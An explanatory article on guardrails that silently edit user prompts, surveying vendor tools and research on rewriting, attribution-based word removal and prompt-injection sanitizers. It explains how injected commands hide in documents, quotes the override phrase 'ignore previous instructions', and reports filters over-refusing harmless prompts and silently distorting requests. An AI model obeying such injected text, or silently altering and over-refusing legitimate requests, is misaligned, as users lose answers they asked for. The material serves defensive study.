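# When Input Sanitization Silently Changes What the User Asked

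## What is input sanitization, and why would a system edit a prompt?

Input sanitization means changing a prompt, the text a user sends to an AI system, before the model reads it. Software between the user and the model, called a filter or guardrail, looks for words or passages that break a rule. It deletes them or replaces them with a placeholder or a milder word, then passes on the edited prompt. Operators do this to keep unsafe or private material from reaching the model, but the edits can change the request, so the model may answer something the user didn't ask.

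Suppose a user enters the harmless prompt "Write a short history of gay bars in Chicago," and the word "gay" is on the filter's list of suspect terms. The system may still pass the prompt unchanged to the model, which then writes the history. Or it may decline and tell the user so, with or without a reason, which is called an open refusal. The user then has no answer, but can reword the question, complain or go to another service.

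The system may also delete the word "gay" and answer the edited prompt. If it shows the user the new wording, "Write a short history of bars in Chicago", before or with the answer, it has made a disclosed edit, and the user can object. If it doesn't show the new wording, it has made a silent edit. The user then receives a competent essay on Prohibition and neighborhood taverns, and might guess that the model misread the question or has little information on gay history. Because the shortened sentence is grammatical, nothing in the answer reveals the deletion. Removing one word has removed the subject of the request, and this difference in meaning between the user's request and the edited prompt is called intent distortion.

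### The path from user to model

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a typical use of Model Armor, a screening service for companies that build AI applications. Model Armor inspects the prompt a user gives the application, and the prompt "or sanitized prompt" goes to the model. Model Armor then inspects the model's response, and the response or a cleaned version of it goes back to the user. Only the first inspection can change the question, because the second, which can trim or withhold the answer, happens after the model has processed the prompt.

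Several parties control this path, and the user controls only the first step. The application's operator, which might be a bank or a school, builds the interface, chooses the filters and sets how strict they are. The filter usually comes from a vendor, and the model often comes from another company. *Guardrails Configuration* shows how a developer using NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, turns on each check by naming it in a settings file. A company can also put a gateway such as LiteLLM between its applications and the models they call, in which case the gateway's administrator chooses the checks.

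The operator also decides what the user learns. Model Armor returns a verdict, the service that called it does any blocking, and the application determines the wording of any message. Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock Guardrails, returns the matched text to the application, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (PII is personally identifiable information). If the operator logs model calls, the logs contain the original request. An operator on Bedrock can therefore tell a user exactly what changed.

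### Flags, thresholds and mistakes

A flag marks a word or a whole prompt that may break a rule. The crudest filters check the prompt against a list of blocked words. In LiteLLM's demonstration, the administrator blocks the word "blue", and the greeting "hi blue" triggers the filter. Other filters use a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how abusive, hateful or unsafe text appears, for instance from 0 to 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags any text that scores above it.

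The names of these settings are easy to misread because "high" means nearly opposite things in Model Armor and Bedrock. In Model Armor, it flags only near-certain violations. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a Bedrock content filter at strength HIGH blocks text even when the classifier has low confidence that it is harmful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 1,000 prompts in a day and 50 of them are harmful.

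| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Harmful prompts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| All prompts | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags, in this case 38 out of 950, or 4 percent. Because harmless prompts heavily outnumber harmful ones, those 38 make up nearly half of the 78 flags. A higher threshold would flag fewer harmless prompts but let more harmful ones through. Google Cloud advises against its most sensitive setting for general categories such as hate speech because of the high risk of blocking harmless content.

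An average can also hide differences in error rates between groups. If 100 of the 950 harmless prompts come from speakers of one dialect, and the filter flags 21 of those but only 17 of the other 850, the error rate is 21 percent for that dialect and 2 percent for everyone else. The overall rate is still 4 percent.

The harm from these errors depends on what the system does after it flags a prompt. If it refuses openly, 38 people know that something went wrong. Google Cloud recommends giving users a way to report wrongful blocks, since their reports help operators tune the filter. If the system silently edits the prompt instead, the user doesn't know there is an error to report, so the operator loses that feedback too.

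### Reasons for editing

Privacy is the best-established reason. Netresearch's *ADR-087* (2026), a design record for an AI extension to the website software TYPO3, starts with the case of a user who pastes in a secret, such as an access key, that should not be sent verbatim to an outside company. Removing the secret protects the user and usually leaves the question intact. In LiteLLM's documentation, for example, "Contact me at john@example.com" reaches the model as "Contact me at [EMAIL_REDACTED]".

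Masking personal data can remove information the model needs to answer a question. The sample settings that NVIDIA publishes with NeMo Guardrails mask people's names in user input, so "Who was Ada Lovelace?" could reach the model with a placeholder instead of her name. AWS's Bedrock can mask ages, and AWS gives "I am 40 years old" as an example of what its filter recognizes. If the user is asking about a training plan or a pension, the answer depends on that age. *Content filters in Guardrails*, from the software company Cloudera, includes references to nationality, religion and political groups among the personal data that an operator may mask. Cloudera also offers a setting that passes the original value to connected tools, for instance to look up a customer by email address, while the model sees only the placeholder.

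The second motive is to remove harmful content. An operator may not want a model to engage with slurs, sexual material or threats. Editing the prompt instead of refusing it means the conversation can continue. A customer who swears while asking for a refund still gets help with the refund, and if the filter was wrong, the user loses a word instead of an answer. This works only if the request keeps its meaning without the deleted word.

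The remaining reason to edit a prompt is security. Red Hat, an enterprise software company, explains that language models receive a developer's instructions and a user's data as a single stream of text and have no built-in way to tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by writing text that passes for a command, which is called prompt injection. The attacker may be the user or, more troublingly, a third party who hides the command in a web page, email or document that the system later reads on the user's behalf. *Input threats*, part of the AI guidance from the software-security foundation OWASP, lists possible responses to a detected attack, including stopping altogether and continuing after trimming the prompt or removing sensitive content.

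Cleaning a third party's text differs from editing the user's own words. If someone asks for a summary of a web page and the filter strips a hidden line addressed to the assistant, the request is still for a summary of that page, though a bad filter can spoil the answer by removing something that mattered. If the filter removes a word from the instruction itself, it in effect changes what the user asked for. NVIDIA's toolkit separates the two cases, with "input rails" that act on what the user typed and "retrieval rails" that act on passages the system fetched from a document store.

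A user's request is harder to separate from someone else's text when the user pastes that text into the prompt. If a teacher pastes in an abusive message and asks how to respond, a filter that runs over the whole prompt will treat the quoted abuse and the question alike.

### From web forms to sentences

Sanitization began in web programming. When a visitor types a name into a form, the website often inserts it into a database command. The name O'Brien contains an apostrophe, and in the database language SQL an apostrophe can mark the end of a piece of text. Whatever follows may then run as a command, so attackers learned to type commands into name fields. Programmers responded by escaping the apostrophe, which means writing it twice. The database reads the pair as one ordinary apostrophe, and O'Brien's name stays exactly as he typed it. A parameterized query is safer because it sends the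 command and the visitor's text separately.

Neither remedy carries over to prompts. OWASP points out that a prompt has no equivalent of the parameterized query, since instructions and data share the same space, and IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* likewise describes inputs to a language model as hard to parameterize. Escaping fails because the danger lies in the meaning of the text. As security vendor Arcjet's page *AI agent security* puts it, "Ignore your previous instructions" is "not dangerous because of its punctuation". To remove that meaning, a filter has to delete or replace words, and the original words are not restored afterward as the apostrophe in O'Brien is.

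Routine cleaning of a prompt can change the user's question. OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* includes sample code that first refuses prompts that look like attacks and then cleans the rest. The cleaning step replaces phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" with the tag [FILTERED]. It also shrinks any run of four or more identical characters to a single one, since attackers stretch words to evade filters. That rule turns 10000 into 10. A user who asks what 10000 dollars would earn in a year at 4 percent would get the interest on ten dollars, and the code would not tell them why. The refusal check looks for scrambled spellings of words such as "system" and "delete", but it also matches the correct spellings, so it would reject a question about the immune system. It is unknown how many products have copied this sample code.

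OWASP recommends normalizing unusual characters with the NFKC standard, which replaces variant forms with plain ones and exposes some disguised text. If a system sends the normalized text to the model, the model receives 25 instead of 2⁵.

### What current software offers

Manuals sometimes use "sanitize" to mean inspecting a prompt without editing it. AWS's *GENSEC04-BP02 Sanitize and validate user inputs to foundation models* mostly recommends inspecting prompts by searching for keywords, running a guardrail, or asking a second model whether the prompt is safe. Google Cloud's function for screening prompts is called SanitizeUserPrompt, but with the basic privacy settings it only inspects for sensitive data.

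Editing a prompt, rather than refusing it, is a standard option. According to NVIDIA's *Presidio Integration*, developers using NeMo Guardrails can choose to "detect" sensitive data, which makes the bot refuse, or to "mask" it, which makes the bot hide the sensitive parts and continue. Other tools offer much the same choice.

| Software | What it can change in a prompt | What it can do instead |
|---|---|---|
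| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | Masks names, email addresses and other listed data, including words the developer adds | Refuse |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Replaces personal data, or text that fits a custom pattern, with a tag such as {NAME} | Block with the operator's message, or only report |
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | Redacts or substitutes sensitive data, in its advanced privacy settings | Block, or only log |
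| LiteLLM | Replaces listed keywords and patterns with a tag | Reject with an error, or only log |
| Cloudera's guardrails (Cloudera) | Replaces listed words with asterisks and personal data with a placeholder | Reject |
| TYPO3 extension (Netresearch) | Rewrites the prompt in place; the filter supplied with it masks secrets | Deny, or hold for approval |

Most of these options are meant for private data. AWS restricts masking to its sensitive-information filters, so Bedrock's filters for hate or violence can block or report a prompt but cannot edit it. Google Cloud likewise describes blocking suspected attacks rather than rewriting them. This suggests that the large cloud vendors don't intend prompts to be edited for offensiveness.

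Bedrock will mask anything that fits a pattern the operator writes, and LiteLLM and Cloudera will mask any word on the operator's list. The documented examples are booking numbers, company secrets and access keys, but an operator could use the same settings to strip "gay" from every prompt. According to NVIDIA, an input rail in NeMo Guardrails can go further and rephrase what the user wrote.

These tools also make a refusal much harder to overlook than an edit. LiteLLM returns an error naming the pattern it found when it blocks a request, but it forwards a masked request. In the TYPO3 extension, a denial raises an exception that the calling program has to handle, whereas a redaction changes the text and lets the call proceed. A developer can therefore set up masking without deciding what the user will see, a decision that blocking requires, so a silent edit need not involve any wish to conceal.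 OWASP similarly calls it best practice to inform users when a system blocks their input, unless the input is clearly malicious, but its wording doesn't cover a prompt that a system trims and sends on.

Some of these mechanisms are recent. In April 2025, AWS made both blocking and masking available for prompts as well as responses (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications*, 2025). The TYPO3 record dates from July 2026.

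Documentation that lists prompt editing as an option does not show how often developers use it. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input and output rails as the most common kinds, but does not specify how many input rails edit prompts and how many only block them. Better figures may come from NeMo Guardrails, which sends NVIDIA anonymous counts of the features developers have active, unless they opt out. NVIDIA has promised to share adoption trends. The counts exclude the prompts, so they might show how many applications mask user input, but not how often masking changed the question.

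## How does a filter choose the words it removes, and what replaces them?

To edit a flagged prompt, software has to find the words that triggered the flag, then delete or replace them. Finding them is trivial with a word list, because they are the words that match the list. A toxicity classifier gives the whole prompt one score, so an editor built on a classifier needs an extra step, called attribution, to trace that score to particular words. Some systems skip the search and have a second language model write a new prompt.

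Much of the research on editing users' words is about image generators, where a prompt is a caption such as "a tiled bathroom with a toilet and sink inside of it". An edit that works on captions may work less well on a long question to a chatbot.

### Word lists and patterns

*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes VALOR, a safety system whose first check flags any prompt containing a word on a blocked list. Filters can also match text patterns, so one rule for characters on either side of an @ sign catches most email addresses. Each match has a definite beginning and end, so the filter can cut or mask exactly the matched text. An operator can also read the list and predict what it will catch.

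Matching words against a list doesn't account for context. It treats "naked" the same way in a pornographic request and in "naked running is forbidden", an example from Zhao and colleagues, and it misses any paraphrase that avoids the listed words. VALOR therefore also checks meaning by converting the prompt into an embedding, a series of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this embedding with those of a set of unsafe phrases using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. VALOR flags the prompt if its similarity to any phrase exceeds a threshold. It also checks for a sensitive place combined with an unsuitable act, such as pole dancing in a congress.

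The similarity check helps the system catch more harmful prompts, but it also leads the system to flag more harmless ones. On 412 prompts about behavior in places such as mosques and memorials, the full system wrongly flagged 6.5 percent of the harmless prompts and missed 11.2 percent of the harmful ones. Without the similarity check, it wrongly flagged 4.6 percent and missed 16.6 percent. These figures measure flagging, before any edit. The added checks flag the prompt as a whole, so they don't identify a word for the system to delete.

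### From a score to a word

Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, trace a flag back to specific words in the prompt. Their detector, HyPE, runs each prompt through an existing text encoder, which maps it to a point in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits hierarchies of general and specific ideas. Harmless prompts tend to cluster together in this space, and harmful ones lie farther out.

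HyPE then learns how large the harmless region should be. It trains only on harmless prompts, although the encoder underneath had already learned from pairs of safe and unsafe examples. The center of the region is fixed, so training sets a single number, the radius R, by minimizing

½R² + (1/nν) Σ max(0, dᵢ − R)

Here dᵢ is the distance of the i-th training prompt from the center, n is the number of training prompts, and ν is a setting the researchers choose. The first term favors a small region. The second penalizes each harmless prompt left outside, in proportion to how far outside it lies. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero shows that the best radius leaves a share νR of the training prompts outside, so the method excludes some harmless prompts by design. Maljkovic and colleagues chose ν = 0.0325. Larger values eventually shrank the region so much that HyPE flagged most harmless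 prompts.

After training, HyPE flags any prompt farther than R from the center. In effect, it treats unusual prompts as suspect. Prompts that resemble the training captions usually pass, and HyPE correctly passed 99 percent of 30,000 everyday image captions.

HyPE performs much worse on borderline prompts. One test set pairs 182 harmful prompts with harmless counterparts, such as "A woman in red lingerie is dancing with a man". HyPE caught 93 percent of the harmful prompts, but only 68 percent of its flags were correct. Because the set has equal numbers of both kinds, the false positive rate works out to about 44 percent. The same calculation gives about 2 percent on the main English test set and about 33 percent on its machine translation into Spanish, though translation errors may explain part of that gap.

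Once HyPE flags a prompt, a second module, HyPS, looks for the words responsible. It uses integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed for explaining the output of any neural network. The method compares the input with a blank baseline, which for text can be an embedding of zeros, and divides the difference in output among the parts of the input. The score for part i is

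IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and F is the network's output. As α runs from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the blank baseline to the full prompt. The fraction inside the integral is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if xᵢ moved slightly at that point. The integral averages the gradients along the path, and the formula multiplies that average by the distance xᵢ has moved.

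The averaging matters because a gradient taken only at the end of the path can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. The gradient at an input of 2 is zero, which wrongly suggests that the input had no effect. The average gradient along the path from 0 to 2 is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. Similarly, a very explicit prompt can be so far past the detector's boundary that a small change to its worst word barely changes the detector's output.

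Integrated gradients also have a property called completeness, which means the scores for all the parts add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference in output between the prompt and the blank baseline.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so HyPS first gets a score for each token and then adds up the scores of the tokens that make up each word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the encoder splits "undressed" into "un", with a score of 0.1, and "dressed", with a score of 0.5. The whole word scores 0.6, and HyPS ranks it against the other words in the prompt.

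A high score shows that a word influenced this detector, not that the word is harmful. If the detector has learned to react to a harmless word, integrated gradients will give that word a high score. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate a network's errors from errors in the attribution method. When Maljkovic and colleagues collected the top-ranked word from each harmful prompt, the most frequent ones were plainly sexual or violent. When they collected the top two, "woman" and "legs" also appeared, which they explain by the presence of harmful words alongside these two. An editor that deletes the top two words could therefore delete the subject of the picture.

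### From a word to its replacement

The simplest edit Maljkovic and colleagues tested deletes the top-ranked words. Another replaces each word with an antonym from the Merriam-Webster thesaurus, so "naked" becomes "clothed", and deletes the word only if it has no suitable antonym. If there are several antonyms, the program picks the one whose embedding is closest to the original word's.

The most elaborate edit also starts with antonyms, but uses a language model, Qwen3-14B, to find a replacement when the thesaurus has none. In the researchers' example, "masturbating" becomes "sitting". Although the system was meant to improve on word lists, the model's instructions at this last stage depend on whether the word appears on a public list of more than 1,400 sexual and offensive words. If it does, the model must replace it. If it doesn't, the researchers tell the model that the word may be safe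 and to consider the whole sentence. The model should leave "beach" alone in a sexual sentence set on a beach, but in "a bird eating a head" it should change "head" to something like "fruit" or "bread".

The instructions also rule out placeholders such as [REMOVED] and any explanation of the change, so the output is an ordinary sentence with no sign of an edit. With a tag such as [EMAIL_REDACTED], anyone who reads the edited prompt can at least see that something is missing. To disclose the edit, an operator would have to keep the original and compare it with the output.

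Replacing words with their antonyms makes sense for reversing a harmful request, but it is a poor way to preserve a harmless one. If an art student asks for a naked figure in the style of a Renaissance study and the filter changes "naked" to "clothed", the student gets a different picture, even though the rest of the prompt is unchanged.

Maljkovic and colleagues tested the edits by applying them to harmful prompts that HyPE had flagged, then running HyPE again. This time, 85 percent of the prompts passed after word removal, and 65 percent passed after antonym-plus-model replacement. Because HyPE had also chosen the words to edit, these figures measure how well the edits get prompts past HyPE, and they don't independently establish that the new prompts are safe.

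The researchers also measured how similar the edited prompts were to the originals. For antonym-plus-model replacement, the mean cosine similarity was 0.82 with embeddings from SBERT, a sentence encoder, and 0.87 with embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and text. They conclude that the edit can remove harmful elements without compromising the user's intent. The scores only weakly support this, because an edited sentence can still score as very similar to the original when one changed word has reversed its meaning.

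In an image retrieval test, researchers used each of 3,702 captions of unsafe images to search a collection, before and after the caption was edited.

| Search text | Top result matches the original caption | Top result is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Original harmful caption | 39.49% | 0% |
| After word removal | 6.91% | 49.34% |
| After antonyms, with removal as the fallback | 7.02% | 49.00% |
| After antonyms, with the model as the fallback | 7.08% | 49.29% |

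Part of the fall from 39.49 percent to about 7 percent is intended, since the image matching the original caption was unsafe and the edit should steer the search away from it. The figures don't separate this intended effect from the loss of harmless details, such as the setting or the number of people. The language model's replacements read better than sentences with words deleted, but they had almost no advantage over deletion in this test, and about half of the top results were still unsafe.

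The editing tests used only harmful prompts, so they don't measure what HyPS would do to a harmless prompt that HyPE flags by mistake. This is a large gap, given HyPE's false positive rate on borderline prompts. HyPE made many errors on the researchers' 182 harmless counterparts, and running HyPS on the ones it flagged would have begun to fill the gap.

### Edits with no readable result

Some filters leave the user's words alone and change the numbers that represent them, called embeddings. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, PromptSan-Modify. An NSFW classifier scores the prompt, and if the score is too high, the program calculates how sensitive the score is to each token. It then takes roughly the tenth of the tokens that affect the score most and adjusts their embeddings in small steps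 to lower it. The image generator works from the adjusted embeddings.

The adjusted embeddings may not correspond to any word, so the operator may have no edited prompt to show. The operator could still tell the user that the system had altered the prompt and highlight the affected words, but could not say what had replaced them. A related version, PromptSan-Suffix, attaches the same 20 learned embeddings to the end of every flagged prompt, so there is no particular word to highlight.

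*PurifyGen* (2025) argues for editing as few tokens as possible. In most prompts, a few words carry the objectionable meaning and the rest carry the user's intent, so masking or replacing everything destroys fluency and expression. PurifyGen therefore replaces the embedding of each risky token with a "purified" one and leaves the others unchanged. This protects the surrounding words, but it doesn't help when the risky token names what the user is asking about, as "gay" does in a question about gay bars.

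Xie and colleagues tested their system on 30,000 ordinary, harmless image captions. Its images matched the captions about as well as images from five competing safety methods. But everyday captions rarely trigger a classifier for sexual or violent content, so this result mostly describes prompts that the system did not need to edit.

### Rewriting the whole prompt

A second language model can reword the entire request, which avoids the grammatical problems of deletion but gives the model far more freedom to change the meaning. In VALOR, the rewriting model's instructions depend on why the system flagged the prompt. For general unsafe content, Zhao and colleagues tell it to replace sex, violence, hate, self-harm and illegal activity with respectful language, fantasy metaphors or abstract symbols. They also forbid words such as "abuse", "suicide" and "harassment".

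That ban applies regardless of why the user mentioned the subject. If VALOR flagged a request for a poster about a suicide-prevention helpline, the rewriting model would have to describe the poster without the word "suicide". The researchers anticipated part of this problem and added a separate check that analyzes the prompt's grammar to see whether a word such as "forbidden" applies to an unsafe act. If it does, the rewriting model gets an instruction for ambiguous cases. Rewriting can help the user in such cases, because image generators handle negation badly and may respond to "naked running is forbidden" with a picture of naked running.

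VALOR uses the new prompt only if it passes another safety check. If the resulting image is still unsafe, the system adds a phrase such as "in illustration style" and tries again. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a style change that preserves the user's meaning, but someone who asked for a photograph would get a drawing.

A version of VALOR that rewrites every prompt without checking first had a false positive rate of 100 percent, against 6.5 percent for the full system. The 100 percent follows from the definition, since this version rewrites every harmless prompt, and it doesn't measure how many of those prompts changed in meaning. On ordinary captions, images from the full system matched the prompts as closely as images from the unprotected generator, probably because VALOR passed most of those captions unchanged. VALOR therefore protects harmless users mainly by selecting which prompts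 to rewrite.

A system can also rewrite a prompt that contains nothing objectionable. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* describes a model that examines both the prompt and the image generated from it.

In an example from the same 2025 paper, the prompt is "A cute puppy" but the image shows a violent scene, and the model changes the prompt to "A cute puppy playing in the park". The image generator was at fault, and the edit added a park that the user hadn't requested, though the user would probably welcome the change here.

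*ReFrame* (2026), a method for models that accept both images and text, instructs the system to preserve a request's goal, constraints, tone and format as far as possible if the request needs no safety rewrite. If it does need one, the system should discard the unsafe request along with its workflow and the answer format the user wanted. A wrongly flagged user could therefore lose harmless specifications too, such as a request for a table. However, ReFrame has fields for the user's intent, the unsafe core of the request and the plan for rewriting it, which an operator could use to explain the edit to the user.

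### Removing instructions from documents

Attribution can also protect a user's request from someone else's text. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find commands that an attacker has hidden in a long document. The program tells a small language model to do whatever the document says, and has it produce a single token. The model's attention weights then indicate how strongly each token in the document influenced that output. A run of neighboring tokens with high weights probably contains a command, so the program deletes the run if its peak exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times before passing the document to the main model.

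PISanitizer does not use the user's instruction in this search. When the researchers searched with the user's question instead, the score for answering questions about clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42, because the tokens with high attention included the ones that held the answer. With the intended design, PISanitizer removed an average of 0.81 tokens from clean texts that were thousands of tokens long. Performance was unchanged on all six tasks, which included summarizing reports and completing code.

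*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) describes SONAR, a system that deletes whole sentences. SONAR uses a model trained to determine whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. A sentence about a company's revenue doesn't conflict with the instruction "Summarize this document", but a command to ignore that instruction does. SONAR scores every sentence for conflict with the user's instruction and looks for outliers within the document. It then also deletes suspicious neighboring sentences and sentences closely related to them in meaning.

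SONAR also deletes sentences that strongly resemble commands, even if they don't contradict the user. That could be a problem for recipes and repair manuals, which consist largely of commands. Unless the document has only one sentence, SONAR removes the most suspicious one even if none stands out, in case an attack is well hidden.

On clean text, this policy lowered a score for how well the answer addressed the user's task by between 2.5 and 5.5 points out of 100 across five models, or about 4 on average. Datta and colleagues consider the loss of one sentence negligible in a longer document, but the clean texts they tested averaged only 2.2 sentences. Their score also does not measure factual correctness, so a summary that omitted a fact from the deleted sentence could still receive full marks.

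Both systems depend on the application keeping the user's instruction separate from the document, so neither is built for text the user pastes into the prompt.

### Rewriting a prompt to expose its intent

Rewriting can also make a request sound more dangerous. *SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) describes a system meant to detect harmful requests hidden behind a story, a role or a claimed research purpose. A language model writes five more direct versions of the prompt, without adding aims or softening harmful ones. Four other models score the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four scores for each version.

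If any version of the prompt scores 6 or more for risk, SRD-GUARD blocks the request. If all versions score below 3, the main model receives the original unchanged. Otherwise, the system compares the average score of the five rewrites with the original's score. If the average is no higher, the main model receives the original with a safety warning. If the average is higher, the main model receives the riskiest rewrite instead of the original, also with a warning.

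The rewrites are therefore used mainly to judge risk, but in this last case one of them replaces the user's wording. Wang and colleagues chose the riskiest version because the main model is more likely to recognize and refuse a harmful request in that form. This choice can also hurt a harmless user. For example, a nurse writing a leaflet for parents might ask which household medicines are most dangerous to toddlers. If a rewrite dropped the leaflet as unnecessary context, the main model would receive only a question about poisoning toddlers, with a warning attached. If it refused, the nurse would get a refusal to a question she hadn't asked in that form.

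The researchers tested SRD-GUARD on 300 harmless prompts that touch on sensitive subjects. With it in place, one model refused 8 percent of them and another refused 12 percent, each only about 2 percentage points more than without it. When one model scored the risk instead of four, the refusal rates rose to 37 and 50 percent. These rates don't include harmless prompts that the system replaced with a riskier version and the main model then answered.

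## Does the edited prompt still ask what the user asked?

Whether an edit changes a request depends on the affected word's role in the sentence. The prompts below are invented examples, each showing one kind of intent distortion.

| What the edit loses | User's prompt | Edited prompt | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic | Where can I get rape counseling tonight? | Where can I get counseling tonight? | General therapists and helplines |
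| The action | How do I kill a Python process from the terminal? | How do I a Python process from the terminal? | Possibly how to start one |
| The direction | How can I help a friend who hates her body? | How can I help a friend who loves her body? | Ways to encourage her confidence |
| The quoted abuse | My coworker called me a stupid bitch. How should I respond? | My coworker called me. How should I respond? | How to return a phone call |
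| The person's identity | Which cancer screenings does a trans man need at 45? | Which cancer screenings does a man need at 45? | A list that leaves out cervical screening |

Only the second edited prompt is visibly broken. The model might ask what the user meant, or it might guess that the missing word is "run". Replacing "kill" with "stop" would have worked well here, since the two words mean the same thing when the object is a computer process. The other four edited prompts are ordinary English, and nothing in them would lead a model to ask for clarification.

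In the fourth example, the user was reporting an insult, and the response needed to address it. In the fifth, the answer may be accurate for most men and still omit a test that a trans man with a cervix needs. He may have asked because he didn't know which tests he needed, so he may not notice the omission.

An edit can reverse a request by substituting an antonym, as when HyPS replaced "naked" with "clothed", or by dropping a negation. Without "never", "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" becomes a request for products to mix. These kinds of distortion also overlap. In the request for a history of gay bars in Chicago, "gay" is both an identity term and the topic.

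### Why a high similarity score proves little

A common way to check an edit is to compare the embeddings of the two prompts. If the embeddings are the lists of numbers a and b, each with D entries, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_D b_D) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Dividing by the lengths of the embeddings, ‖a‖ and ‖b‖, leaves a number that depends only on the angle between them.

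A simplified case shows why deleting one word hardly lowers the similarity score. Suppose every word in a prompt has an embedding of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and the prompt's embedding is their sum. If one of n words is deleted, the cosine similarity between the original and edited prompts is √((n − 1)/n). "Write a short history of gay bars in Chicago" has nine words, so deleting "gay" gives 0.94, and so does deleting "short". In a 50-word prompt, the score would be 0.99. Real encoders use context and weight words unequally, but the many unchanged words in a long prompt still help keep the score high.

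Embedding models can score a reversal of a sentence's meaning as more similar to the original than a faithful paraphrase is. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated version and with a paraphrase that human raters had scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negated version closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave a tie.

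Cao then ran a larger test on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Among pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in about 52 percent of cases, averaged across the models. Among the most similar pairs, rated above 0.8, the negation was still at least as close as the partner in 23 percent of cases.

The embedding does register the word "not". *Similarity Is Not Logic*, a 2026 paper on models that match images with text, measured the difference between the embeddings of "X" and "not X". *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a difference equal to 31 percent of an embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction from one concept to another. Cosine similarity shrinks that difference. For two embeddings of length 1,

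cos(a, b) = 1 − ‖a − b‖² / 2

so a difference of 0.31 gives a similarity of about 0.95. A program that looked specifically for the direction of "not" could pick up the reversal, while one that only checks whether the score exceeds 0.9 would miss it.

Antonyms cause a similar problem for a different reason. Embedding models learn from the contexts in which words appear, and "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which describes how a large Turkish synonym graph was built, notes that antonyms can therefore look as similar as true synonyms.

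There is also no fixed scale for interpreting these scores. In Cao's test, most models gave values between 0.2 and 0.8 to pairs that people considered almost unrelated, and one family of models gave them 0.6 or more. The similarity scores that Maljkovic and colleagues reported for HyPS are therefore hard to interpret without scores from the same encoders for known good and bad edits.

### Entailment in both directions

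A stricter test uses entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) defines two texts as paraphrases when the entailment runs both ways:

(φ₁ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₂ and (φ₂ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₁

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the logical meanings of the two texts, B is the background knowledge that speakers share, and ⊨ means "entails". The survey extends the definition to questions. A request is neither true nor false, but a checker can turn it into a statement about what the user wants.

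Someone who wants a history of gay bars in Chicago wants a history of at least some bars in Chicago, but the reverse doesn't follow. Deletions usually produce this one-way entailment because, as *Machine Translation Evaluation using Bi-directional Entailment* (2019) explains, an entailed text contains a subset of the other text's information. Replacing a word with its antonym usually breaks the entailment in both directions.

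Much then depends on how the checker treats a one-way match. *BALAR* (2026), a paper on systems that ask questions before answering, accepts one when scoring puzzle answers if the other direction is neutral, on the grounds that such an answer often omits only minor details. That is reasonable for puzzles, but applied to prompts, the same rule would approve the deletion of "gay".

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) applies stricter checks to reworded test questions. Language models acting as judges must agree that the new version asks the same question, without adding or removing constraints or changing the sentiment. A separate entailment model must then score the two versions above 0.75 in each direction. An operator could run these checks on an edited prompt and, if it failed, show the user the edit or decline to answer.

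The strict test also raises false alarms. In the corpus behind *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators found two-way entailment in only 64 percent of the pairs they had labeled as paraphrases. Another 28 percent had entailment in one direction, and 8 percent had none. Having a higher chance of getting something doesn't entail getting it, even if two headlines use the phrases interchangeably. This seems tolerable for prompts, because a moment spent confirming a harmless edit is a smaller problem for the user than a missed distortion that leaves their question unanswered.

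### Comparing the answers

The third approach is to send both prompts to the model and compare the responses. This measures the effect on the user more directly, and it allows for deletions that don't matter. *Prϵϵmpt* (2025), which describes a privacy sanitizer, defines usefulness this way, separately for each prompt. For example, removing a person's age from a prompt shouldn't change the answer if the prompt asks for the average age of New York's population, but it may if the prompt asks for medical advice.

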